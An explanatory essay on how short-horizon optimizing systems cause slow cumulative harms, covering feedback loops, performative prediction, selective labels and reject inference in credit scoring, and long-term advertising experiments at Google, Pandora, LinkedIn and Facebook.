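# Slow Cumulative Harms from Short-Horizon Optimizing Systems: Feeds, Policing, Credit and the Lessons for AI Agents

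## Short-horizon optimizers and how small effects add up

A short-horizon optimizer is a system that picks each action for its result within one step, one session or a short measuring window. Common examples are credit-scoring models that estimate whether an applicant will repay a particular loan, advertising systems that choose the ad most likely to draw a click, social media feeds that rank posts by the reactions they are likely to get, and predictive policing software that picks tomorrow's patrol areas from past crime reports. A single choice rarely matters much, but a system that makes millions of them about the same people over years can change both those people and the records its operators use to train it. The system does not account for the total of those changes when it makes each choice.

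### Objective, horizon and feedback loop

An objective is the quantity that designers set a system to maximize or minimize, such as clicks, watch time, loan defaults or prediction errors. The horizon is how far ahead the results counted in a decision reach. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial from numerical rewards, one number largely sets the horizon. This discount factor, written γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks each reward according to how many steps away it is. The learner maximizes

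r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of an immediate one. With γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. With γ = 0 only r₀ survives, and researchers call such a learner myopic. A program trained to predict clicks is myopic even if nobody ever chose a discount factor for it, because later effects never enter its error measure.

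*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes feedback loops using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that change over time. A system has a feedback loop, and is called closed-loop rather than open-loop, when its output returns as an input to one of its components. The paper identifies five places where an automated decision can re-enter the process: who turns up to be judged, what those people are like, what the system can observe about them, what outcome follows, and which examples join the training data. It finds that loops can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it.

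### Three time scales

People who argue about short-sighted systems often confuse three durations: how far ahead the system optimizes each decision, how long a period its metric covers, and how often engineers retrain the model. Suppose a video service's model picks the next clip the user is most likely to watch, so it optimizes each decision over the next minute or so. The service's engineers compare two versions of the model by giving each to a random half of users for two weeks (an A/B test) and keeping the version with more hours watched. They retrain the model every night on the day's logs.

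Nightly retraining quickly exposes the model to the consequences of its own earlier choices, but it does not make the service optimize for a longer period. The two-week test affects which models the service keeps, though not how each model picks a clip. A version that happens to bring users back on day ten will tend to win, although nothing in its own training rewarded day ten. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a similar arrangement, in which an inner loop learns and an outer loop compares learners after a fixed interval and copies the better ones. The outer loop can reward effects that are not part of the inner loop's reward, and a short-sighted learner may then act as if it looked ahead. Neither the video service's decisions nor its tests account for an effect that takes two years to build up, however often the engineers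 retrain the model.

Prediction is performative when deploying a model changes the distribution it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as normal wherever models make predictions about people. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) analyzes repeated retraining, in which engineers fit each new model to the data that the last one caused. Let ε measure how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly the slope of the error measure responds to a change in the data, and m how sharply the error measure curves around its minimum. If εβ/m is below 1, and the error measure is suitably smooth and curved, each retraining multiplies the distance to a stable point by at most εβ/m. If εβ/m is 0.5, at most a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

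A stable point is a model that looks optimal on the data it produces, but it isn't necessarily a good model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the incoming data doesn't contradict the model, even where a different model would do better. The basic theory assumes that the same model, left in place, always produces the same data. This matters for slow harm because the theory doesn't cover a user whose taste keeps changing month after month under an unchanged model, though researchers have proposed extensions.

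### How drift arises

Drift, a lasting change in a system's data or in the people it acts on, can arise in three ways. Only one involves an incentive, and the three need different remedies.

A system can skew its own data without needing to change anyone's opinions or habits. A hiring model gets new evidence only about the candidates the firm hired, and a lender learns about repayment only from the borrowers it accepted. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. If the model underrates a group at the start, few of its members are accepted, so there are few records that could correct the mistake. Pagan and colleagues also describe a variant in which people remove themselves. Speech recognition products work worse for non-native speakers, who may stop using them, and the remaining recordings then tilt the next model further toward native speakers. When the system excludes people, accepting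 a random sample of those it would normally reject can expose the error.

Other choices change the person. The news articles a recommender promotes can shift a reader's opinion on a political issue. A lender may charge a higher interest rate to a borrower its model scores as risky, which makes default more likely. A change in what a user wants or chooses is a preference shift. A system can cause one without scoring any better as a result. Detecting a preference shift requires comparing people the system treated with similar people it did not treat, over time.

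The case with an incentive is the one in which the change in people raises the system's score, so that training favors causing it. Krueger and colleagues illustrate it with a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because its predictions improve, or because its users become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put the same point as an identity. Write φ for the model now in use, θ for its possible replacement, and D(φ) and D(θ) for the data that each produces. Then the error of θ once deployed is

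Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A model lowers the first term by fitting people as they are now, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. It lowers the bracket by moving the population to a state in which its errors are smaller, which they call steering. Steering can happen without anyone changing their mind. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, a media outlet that publishes inflammatory content attracts users with extreme views and drives moderate ones away, and this change in audience may look like an improvement in the recommender's metrics.

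Whether training encourages a system to steer its users depends on whether the training procedure takes the resulting gain into account. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behavior would raise performance. They call it revealed if the learner would adopt that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. With a myopic click predictor, the incentive to steer is usually hidden, because the predictor is trained to reduce its current error, which does not reflect how predictable users become later.

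This protection is real but narrow. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, so a system without either incentive can still change them by accident. The changes a system causes are not always harmful. The term "auto-induced distributional shift" refers to any change in a system's inputs caused by its own behavior, including when a collision alarm prevents the collisions it predicts.

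### A worked example

Suppose that each session with a feed moves a user's taste 0.1% of the remaining way toward the content shown. After n sessions, the taste has moved 1 − 0.999ⁿ of the original distance. At one session a day, that is 1.4% after 14 days and 63% after 1,000 days, a little under three years.

The early shift is easy to miss. In an example where users click on a certain kind of post 10% of the time, and would click 20% of the time if their taste shifted fully, the rate after two weeks is 10.14%. A test needs roughly 370,000 independent views in each group to separate that from 10% by two standard errors. A large platform has that many, but someone must decide to look for a change in taste. Engineers who look only at total clicks will count the shift in the new version's favor.

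The 0.1% rate is invented, and the example makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the content always pushes the user in the same direction. If a coin toss chose between two opposite directions each day, most of the pushes would cancel, and the typical displacement after 1,000 sessions would be about 2%. The second is that nothing pulls the user's taste back, though friends, jobs and other media may return it toward where it began. If each session also undoes a fixed share r of the distance the taste has moved so far, drift stops where push and recovery balance, at 0.1% / (0.1% + r) of the full distance.

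| Recovery per session | Shift after 14 sessions | Shift after 1,000 sessions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.4% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 43% | 50% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 9% | 9% |

The middle columns show why extrapolating from short tests is so unreliable. Three scenarios with very different outcomes look nearly identical after two weeks, so even a precise measurement of the early shift would do little to predict the final one. The scenarios differ in how quickly the taste recovers. To learn that rate, researchers must either run the test for much longer or stop the exposure and track the taste afterward.

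*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a formula of the same form for forecasts, in which the true probability of an event moves a fixed fraction of the way toward an expert's prediction. It also models the opposite tendency. For example, a near-certain forecast of victory may keep a candidate's voters at home and make the race closer.

### What people could have known beforehand

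The claim that people should have foreseen a harm combines three questions that can have different answers: did they know the mechanism before deployment, could they have derived the direction of the effect, and could they have estimated its size? In the worked example, anyone who accepts that exposure shapes taste knows the mechanism. Deriving the direction also requires knowing which way the content will lean, and the size depends on a recovery rate that no two-week test reveals. An effect is predictable in aggregate when someone could have stated the direction of the total, and perhaps its rough size, even though nobody could have said what would happen to a particular person.

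Such forecasts can be possible even when publishing them changes the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that they were impossible, because any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered in 1954 that if the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication. But *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can match, on average, the outcomes it helps to bring about and still have the highest error of any predictor under consideration. This happens, for example, when a forecast of 50% turns a nearly certain event into one that happens half the time.

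General warnings about this mechanism predate these machine-learning systems. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), describes a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumor that it will. Merton's main case is closer to selective labels. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers because they considered them strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with little other way to make a living. As evidence that the exclusion led to the strikebreaking, Merton notes that strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries whose unions admitted Black workers.

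In the 1970s, the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was a school program in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' test gains. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test.

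In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can compare long-run policies, because people change their behavior when policy changes, which shifts the relationships the model estimated. Economists of the time relied on the Phillips curve, an apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. By Lucas's account, their curves roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way but missed the adverse shift that followed. He added that short-term objectives should include slow changes of this sort, but policymakers rarely include them.

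These three warnings establish that the general mechanisms were public knowledge, but much less about any particular feed or lender. A warning that applies to every indicator and every policy does not identify which ones will go badly, and none of the three includes an estimate of how large the effects would be.

Old warnings may also seem clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gave readers short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign in Nepal in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. He told some readers which outcome had occurred, often falsely. In all 24 comparisons, those readers rated the reported outcome as more likely than uninformed readers did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In further experiments, people who knew the answer overestimated what they would have known without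 it. The finding is famous, but its replication record is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025.

Selective quotation of warnings is another reason for caution, in addition to that psychology. Suppose critics issue twenty warnings about a new technology and three come true. If later writers quote only those three, the critics look prescient, though only 15% of their warnings came true. Merton described a related trap in which a prophet cites events as proof that he was right from the start, even when the prophecy caused them. He also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people heard it and acted. A fair count therefore has to start from the original warnings, include the ones that failed, and separate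 those that were simply wrong from those that prompted a repair.

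## Credit scoring since the 1950s: lenders learn only from the borrowers they accept

A credit scorecard is a formula that uses facts about a loan applicant to estimate how likely they are to default. Lenders build one by comparing past borrowers who repaid with past borrowers who didn't. In *How Risks Can Be Studied*, Durand (1941) demonstrated the method on 100 good and 100 bad loans from a New England bank. Borrowers with less than three years in their occupation had 30% of the bad loans and 22.2% of the good ones, while those with ten years or more had 22% of the bad loans and 45.5% of the good ones.

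A scorecard repeats this comparison for many characteristics and gives each a number of points. The lender adds up each applicant's points and refuses those whose total is on the wrong side of a cut-off. Fair, Isaac and Company, founded in 1956, began selling such scorecards to American lenders in the late 1950s. Newer models may use thousands of characteristics, but they still learn from past loans.

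The lender's horizon is one loan, and it doesn't consider what it would learn by making that loan. Its records have selective labels, meaning that they show repayment outcomes only for accepted applicants. Banasik and Crook point out in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* that the only bad borrowers available for building a scorecard are therefore those the lender accepted by accident, and that these borrowers are unlikely to differ radically from the good ones.

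Credit bureaus reduce this problem by pooling records from many lenders. If one bank refuses a customer and another lends to her, the bureau still records whether she repays. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) used a model built on bureau records from a nationally representative sample of individuals. But even a bureau has little to record about someone every lender has refused.

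### A cut-off at 10%

Suppose a lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $900 on each default. If the chance of default is p, the expected profit per loan is 100(1 − p) − 900p, or 100 − 1,000p dollars. This reaches zero at p = 10%, so the lender accepts applicants whose estimated risk is below 10%. Suppose also that the lender has misjudged the default risk of two groups and gives its starting estimate for each group as much weight as 500 past loans.

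| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 6% | 12% |
| Lender's starting estimate | 12% | 8% |
| Decision | refuse | accept |
| Expected defaults after 500 applications | no loans, so no data | 60, against 40 forecast |
| Estimate afterwards | 12% | 10% |

The lender loses an average of $20 on each loan to Group B, but it learns from those losses that it underestimated the group's risk, and after about 500 loans it stops lending to the group. Each loan to Group A would have earned $40. Because the lender makes none, it gets no repayment data to correct its overestimate of that group's risk, and it can retrain its model every night for ten years without changing the 12% estimate.

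The asymmetry applies only to errors that cross the cut-off. If the lender estimated a 7% default rate for a group whose true rate was 3%, it would keep lending and soon correct the estimate. The original error can arise by chance, without prejudice or a bad model. Suppose a group's true default rate is 8%, and a lender judges the group only on its first 100 loans. There is an 18% chance that 11 or more of those borrowers default, in which case the lender stops lending to the group and never discovers that it was unlucky. A lucky run in a risky group leads to more loans, which expose the mistake. Wrongful refusals can therefore accumulate from chance alone, and the forgone profit never appears in the lender's accounts.

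Real scorecards rarely treat a group in isolation. They estimate the effect of income or job tenure across all borrowers, so Group A's estimate can change when accepted people who share some of the group's characteristics repay. This may make the estimate more accurate, but it isn't guaranteed to. The example also assumes that the lender's decision affects only what the lender sees. If a loan also changes the borrower's later score, the prediction is performative as well.

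### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Reject inference means estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid and using those estimates to build or correct a scorecard. The crudest method counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Other methods apply the repayment pattern found among accepted borrowers to refused applicants, or give extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble refused ones.

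Whether any of this can work depends on why the lender refused people. If it used only characteristics in its records, then accepted and refused applicants with the same characteristics should repay at the same rate, and a model of the right form can use the accepted applicants to predict how the refused ones would have repaid. If a loan officer overrode the score because of something missing from the file, such as a court judgment, the two groups may repay at different rates even when their records match, and no model built on those records can correct for the difference. The lender can't tell from its data which case applies, because it never observes how the refused applicants would have repaid. Even in the first case, a strict cut-off may leave no accepted borrowers who closely resemble the refused ones, so the model has to extrapolate.

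*Solving sample selection bias in credit scoring rejecting inference* reports the view that reliable reject inference is impossible and that the only robust approach is to accept some rejected applicants and see whether they repay. But the paper itself puts business considerations ahead of statistical ones and recommends using the rejected applications to reproduce the judgment of underwriters and branch managers. For Group A, this would train the new model to repeat their mistake.

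Testing these methods properly requires repayment records for people the lender would normally have refused. The preprint *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such records from Monedo, a financial technology company that made very small loans in Spain. The data covered 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones and 1,967 that the company had approved at random. Of the accepted borrowers, 39% fell behind for at least three consecutive months, compared with 66% of the random sample. Monedo's screening was clearly detecting risk, but a model built from its accepted borrowers would be trained on an unusually safe subset of applicants.

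Their method for improving the scorecard, bias-aware self-learning, labels only some of the rejected applicants. It drops those least like any accepted borrower, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and those most like accepted borrowers, because they would add little information. From a random sample of the rest, a simple model labels the cases it is most confident about, marking more as bad than as good. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The cycle repeats until estimated performance stops improving.

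On the random sample, the method raised the scorecard's AUC from 0.798 to 0.817. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. When the lender accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, the share of bad loans fell from 23.9% to 22.1%. These gains are modest, and only four of the nine corrections that Kozodoi and colleagues tried ranked above ignoring the rejected applicants. Marking them all as bad came last, with an AUC of 0.668.

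Correcting the evaluation helped much more. A lender that tests a new scorecard only on accepted borrowers overestimates its performance. The proposed correction adds rejected applicants to the test, assigns each a random outcome using the probability from an earlier score, measures the scorecard's performance, and averages the results over many draws. The typical error fell from 0.123 to 0.011 for the estimated AUC and from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points for the estimated share of bad loans.

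Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that the better training method adds $2.97 of profit per loan and the better evaluation adds $29.27, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the debt in a default. They took the loan terms from US statistics rather than from Monedo's accounts. The $29.27 figure also seems inconsistent with their statement that better evaluation adds at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be about $21 on a $375 loan. Either figure supports their conclusion that evaluation matters more. It matters more because a lender uses the evaluation to decide how many people to accept, and an optimistic one leads it to accept too many.

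This profit won't necessarily help anyone in Group A. If the old score puts the group's risk at 12%, the corrected evaluation will simulate defaults at that rate, and the refusal will look justified. The method can correct a lender's estimate of its overall losses without correcting a mistake about particular people.

The evidence on the effect of repeated retraining comes from a simulation. Kozodoi and colleagues ran 500 rounds in which a model chose among synthetic applicants and was retrained on those it had accepted. The model improved as its data grew, but it still performed worse than one trained on every applicant's outcome. The bad-loan rate among the applicants it accepted was about six percentage points higher on average, and bias-aware self-learning closed about a quarter of that gap. The applicants came from the same distribution in every round, so the simulation leaves out any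 damage that refusal does to a person's finances.

### Noisy scores for people with thin files

Group A suffers from an estimate that is too high. People with little credit history face a related problem because their scores contain less information. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) combined bureau records on 50 million anonymized US consumers with property, lender and demographic data to examine how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default after a mortgage application. For applicants whom mortgage lenders had refused, the paper looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans.

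The score's AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants. Fitting a separate model for each group or giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training barely narrowed the gap. A better algorithm can do little about the gap's causes. About half of it came from files with few loans, short histories, past defaults or little variety in types of credit. The rest was concentrated in files with no record of default, and Blattner and Nelson attribute that part to differences in how defaults are reported and in how predictable default is to begin with.

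Unlike a plain overestimate, a noisy score errs in both directions. A lender that knows a score is unreliable gives it less weight and relies more on the group's average and other information. A creditworthy applicant then finds it hard to stand out. If the group's average does not meet the cut-off, the lender rejects many people who would have repaid.

To estimate how much harm this does, Blattner and Nelson modelled how mortgage lenders decide. To learn how borrowers near the cut-off repay, they used the fact that banks tend to lend more freely just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages lending throughout a bank's local area. Blattner and Nelson could therefore observe repayments by people whom the same banks might have refused a few months later.

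In the model, the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would shrink the difference in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would be loans worth making that lenders now refuse. These counterfactual estimates assume bell-shaped distributions of risk and noise and no change in the rest of the mortgage market.

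Blattner and Nelson also describe a feedback loop they call credit score hysteresis. People who can't get credit end up with thinner credit files, which make their later scores less informative and credit harder to get. Each link is plausible and their data support several, but they do not track individuals through the whole loop.

### Lending to a random few

The direct remedy is exploratory lending, in which the lender approves a small random share of applicants below the cut-off and trains its model on whether they repay. It would take about 250 such loans to Group A to bring the group's estimated default rate down to 10%, and those loans would earn the lender about $10,000. But the lender's current estimate is 12%, so it expects to lose $5,000 on them. If the true rate were 20%, it would lose $25,000, and it can't find out the true rate without making the loans.

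Random approval also produces few loans to small groups. If the lender approves a random 1% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and Group A makes up 5% of those applicants, it needs 500,000 such applicants in total to make about 250 loans to the group. Concentrating approvals just below the cut-off costs less, but the lender then learns little about applicants with lower scores.

Under the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, Monedo's random sample of 1,967 loans would have cost it about an extra $59 a loan, or roughly $117,000 in total, because 66% of the loans went bad instead of 39%. The lender bears that cost alone, while rivals may benefit once the new repayment records reach a credit bureau.

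Approving applicants at random can also harm borrowers. Durand warned in *Appraisal of Results* (1941), the closing chapter of his study, that an unwise loan could be a disaster for the borrower. A borrower who defaults might lose furniture, a car or even a job, and one who repays might suffer great hardship to do so. This is a serious objection when two thirds of the randomly approved fall months behind. It is weaker for someone who would otherwise borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, as Durand thought many refused applicants would. Small loans limit the harm to both lender and borrower, though whether someone repays $375 may be a poor guide to how they would handle a mortgage.

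A single round of random loans also covers only one period. Researchers have measured the gap between accepted borrowers and applicants as a whole, and the weaker predictions for disadvantaged groups. They have so far only inferred, from the mechanism and from models, how many creditworthy people a lasting overestimate of their risk has kept out, and how much that harmed them over ten or twenty years. To measure this, a lender would have to repeat the random approvals for years and follow the people it continued to refuse.

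### What lenders knew, and when

Chapman (1940) described the problem of learning only from accepted borrowers before anyone sold a commercial scorecard. *Factors Affecting Credit Risk in Personal Lending* studied 2,765 loans from 21 large American banks and noted that credit men had already selected all of the borrowers. Chapman wrote that the records might show that the banks should have been more selective, but could not show that they should have been less selective. If a bank wanted to reach new kinds of customer, he thought the only feasible procedure was probably "to make experimental loans to persons of various classes hitherto considered unacceptable".

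A year later, Durand warned about a subtler mistake. If a bank accepts only people with steady jobs, job stability will hardly distinguish its good borrowers from its bad ones, and a careless analyst might wrongly conclude that stability doesn't matter. Durand concluded that the bank would gain nothing by emphasizing stability more, but that this didn't justify emphasizing it less.

In *The Credit Granting Decision* (1970), Harold Bierman and Warren Hausman showed that analyzing a lending decision over a single period leaves out important future benefits. They compared this approach with one covering many periods, in which the lender revises its estimate of a customer as payments come in.

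Statistical corrections followed over the next two decades. Later researchers trace the reweighting of accepted borrowers to Hsia's law review article, *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1978). The title of Avery's Federal Reserve paper, *Credit scoring models with discriminant analysis and truncated samples* (1981), refers to the problem directly. A truncated sample lacks every case beyond some limit. Greene argued in *A Statistical Model for Credit Scoring* (1992) that data from a major credit card company required methods designed for selected samples. By the time Hand and Henley published *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), the practice was known as reject inference and included several competing techniques.

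The mechanism, the direction of the error and a remedy were available in 1940, although loan officers may not have read the research volume that contained the warning. Durand expected many lenders to decide that statistical analysis of their loans wasn't worth the expense. To measure the size of the error, a bank had to lend to people it expected to default, and few lenders have shared the results of doing so. In 2024, Kozodoi and colleagues identified only one earlier series of reject inference studies with comparable data, by Banasik, Crook and Thomas.

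## Long-run advertising experiments, 2007–2024: what short tests missed

A website can test a change to a page at little cost, whereas a lender has to risk money to find out whether it is refusing the wrong people. The website runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one version or the other, so any difference too large to be luck must come from the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

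Short tests measure immediate reactions well, but people also change their behavior as they get used to a product. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, call this user learning. It includes novelty effects, where interest in something new wears off, and primacy effects, where engagement grows over time.

The effect on advertising is easiest to see in a formula from Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*:

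revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × price per click

Suppose a site shows 20% more ads per session and nothing else changes at first. Revenue rises by 20%, so the change looks good in a two-week test. If users then learn to click on ads 12% less often and to visit 6% less often, revenue falls to 1.2 × 0.88 × 0.94 = 0.993 of its original level, about 0.7% below where it started.

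### How Google isolated what users learn

Google had been working on estimates of long-term value since at least 2007. Its search advertising group studied ads blindness, in which users become less inclined to click on ads, and ads sightedness, in which they become more inclined. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why running an ordinary A/B test for longer isn't enough. The immediate effect of a change is often much larger than the learned effect, and it varies with the seasons and with other updates to the system, so even a small variation can hide the learned effect. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a statistical model.

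The solution was to show one set of browsers the new version and another set the old one for several months, then show both the same page. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw earlier.

This design produces no results until the months of exposure end. To track learning as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues added a group drawn anew each day from a large pool of browsers that almost always got the old page. On any given day, this group and the long-exposed group see the same new page, but the daily group still has habits formed on the old one. The difference in the two groups' behavior measures how much the long-exposed users have learned so far.

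Across ten changes to ad load (the number of ads shown) and ad ranking, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. If k is that rate and L the eventual change, the change after t days is

L(1 − e^(−kt))

A shared rate makes forecasting much easier. In the earlier example of drifting tastes, nobody could predict the final shift from a two-week test without knowing how fast tastes recovered. If past studies have measured the rate, k, engineers can scale up an early result. If 1/k is 60 days, users complete 21% of the change in two weeks and 78% in three months. Scaling up from two weeks would multiply any measurement error almost fivefold, so a longer study would still give a much better forecast.

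The Google group also built a model to predict learning from measures available in a short test. The main driver was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, judged by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. Each data point required a study with about three months of exposure, so the group had very few and kept the model simple to avoid fitting noise. The model predicted reactions to a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but it didn't cover changes to the page's design, which were much harder to understand.

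Google acted on the findings in 2011 by changing its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing a given ad. Experiments on mobile devices followed in 2013, and the company reduced the ad load on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on this work, presents the reduction as one of its two main applications. Hohnhold and colleagues report that it benefited both users and the business. They were judging their own employer's decision, but Google probably wouldn't have made such a large cut if it had doubted the results.

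Google could therefore predict the aggregate effect once it chose to measure it, but it made that choice product by product. It had already changed the auction in 2011 because of long-term studies, while its mobile page still carried about twice as many ads as Google later settled on.

### Longer tests at Pandora and LinkedIn

People can also respond to ads by leaving. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used natural experiments covering ten million visitors to Yahoo's front page. Traffic, searches and clicks fell by as much as 6% among people who saw intrusive ads, and the reduction continued over sixty days.

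The internet radio service Pandora measured how listeners responded to advertising over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. It assigned nine groups, each containing 1% of listeners, to different numbers of ad breaks per hour and ads per break. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the results for almost 35 million people. Because Pandora couldn't fill every ad slot and ran the experiment only in its mobile app, the groups' averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour.

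By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect grew for a year and mostly leveled off after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and 0.07% by the end, so a test of a month or two could have understated the loss by a factor of three. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* again found that listening took more than a year to stabilize, while subscriptions to the ad-free version took less than six months, so the right length for a test depends on the outcome as well as the product.

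Even a threefold error might not have changed Pandora's decision. Pandora usually played about 3.6 ads an hour, so one more ad an hour is an increase of 28%. If listening falls by 2.1%, Pandora still plays about 25% more ads in total. Whether this is profitable depends on ad prices and on how many listeners switch to a subscription. Goli and colleagues had agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss what the results implied for company policy.

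LinkedIn adapted Google's daily comparison for its feed. Yan and colleagues varied the minimum gap between ads from 3 to 9, with 6 as the usual setting. Each fixed setting applied to about a million members for three months. In a separate group of about 50 million, members nearly always saw the usual gap, with a 0.42% chance of a different one. Members who regularly saw densely packed ads became less likely to click on them, and ad revenue from these members gradually fell. These learned changes were much smaller than the immediate effects, but most were still growing after three months.

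The LinkedIn results also show how a total can hide a gradual loss. Daily visitors adapted quickly and then behaved consistently, while less active members kept changing their behavior. There was a measurable long-run effect on the number of different people interacting with the feed, but not on the total number of interactions, because daily and weekly visitors account for most of them.

LinkedIn's effects may have been small because readers can scroll past an ad, while Pandora listeners have to wait for it to end. Three months may also have been too short to show the full effect, since Pandora's was still growing at that point.

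### Evidence that people don't much mind ads

When users click or listen less, the company loses, but the users aren't necessarily worse off. Facebook has an unusually good way to check, because since 2013 it has kept a random 0.5% of its users in a holdout that sees almost no ads. A holdout is a group excluded from one or more changes to measure their cumulative effect. Facebook assigns users to it when they open an account and doesn't tell them. In 2022, when Facebook had 2.9 billion users, the holdout included about 14.5 million people.

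In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people inside and outside the holdout in 13 countries. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a set sum, which ranged from $5 to $100 in the United States. Each choice had a 2% chance of becoming a real offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median value of a month of Facebook was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads ran from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25, so a large loss for the median user is unlikely. Users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on the site, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that time spent is a poor measure of value.

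*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, had four employees of Meta, Facebook's owner, among its seven authors, and a fifth worked there during the research. Its estimates for single countries are much less precise. Slides on the study give US medians of $52.90 without ads and $48.53 with them, and the margin of error includes both no effect and a loss of more than $12. The survey reached only active users, so it missed anyone ads had driven away. But users with and without ads had held their accounts for similar lengths of time, which suggests few people had left for that reason. A bigger limitation is that the groups differ only in whether they see ads, so comparing them can't show whether dependence on advertising has changed the rest of the service, including how Facebook ranks posts.

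An experiment run from outside the company supports the same conclusion. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 US Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of their ads increased their active time by only 6% and didn't change how much money they would accept to deactivate Facebook. The effect on engagement remained small over 19 weeks. Another version of the extension replaced users' ads with ones originally shown to other people. Its users spent 13% less time on the site in the long run, which suggests that people get some value from relevant ads.

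In an experiment on 3.3 million US users of a search engine, Sahni and Zhang's *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (2020) found that users preferred more advertising. Those who saw more prominent ads ran more searches in more separate sessions than those who saw less prominent ones, and the difference outlasted the experiment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as higher satisfaction, although the experiment measured what people did, not what they reported. Extra searches alone might mean that people were struggling to find things, but that wouldn't easily explain why they came back more often. Newer websites were more likely to advertise, so the ads may have helped people discover sites they would otherwise have missed.

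These results are compatible with Google's, because Hohnhold and colleagues found that good ads make people more willing to look at ads. Predicting the direction of the long-run effect of showing more ads therefore requires knowing how good the ads are.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Few companies can wait 21 months before each decision, so many use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Engineers fit a formula to the complete records of past users to predict, for example, six months of activity from the first week's clicks and visits. They then apply the formula to data from the first week of a new test and compare the average prediction for each group.

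The answer is reliable only under strong assumptions. One is surrogacy, which means that the early measures capture every route by which the change affects the later outcome. Another, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls comparability, is that early and late behavior are related in the same way in the new test as in the old data.

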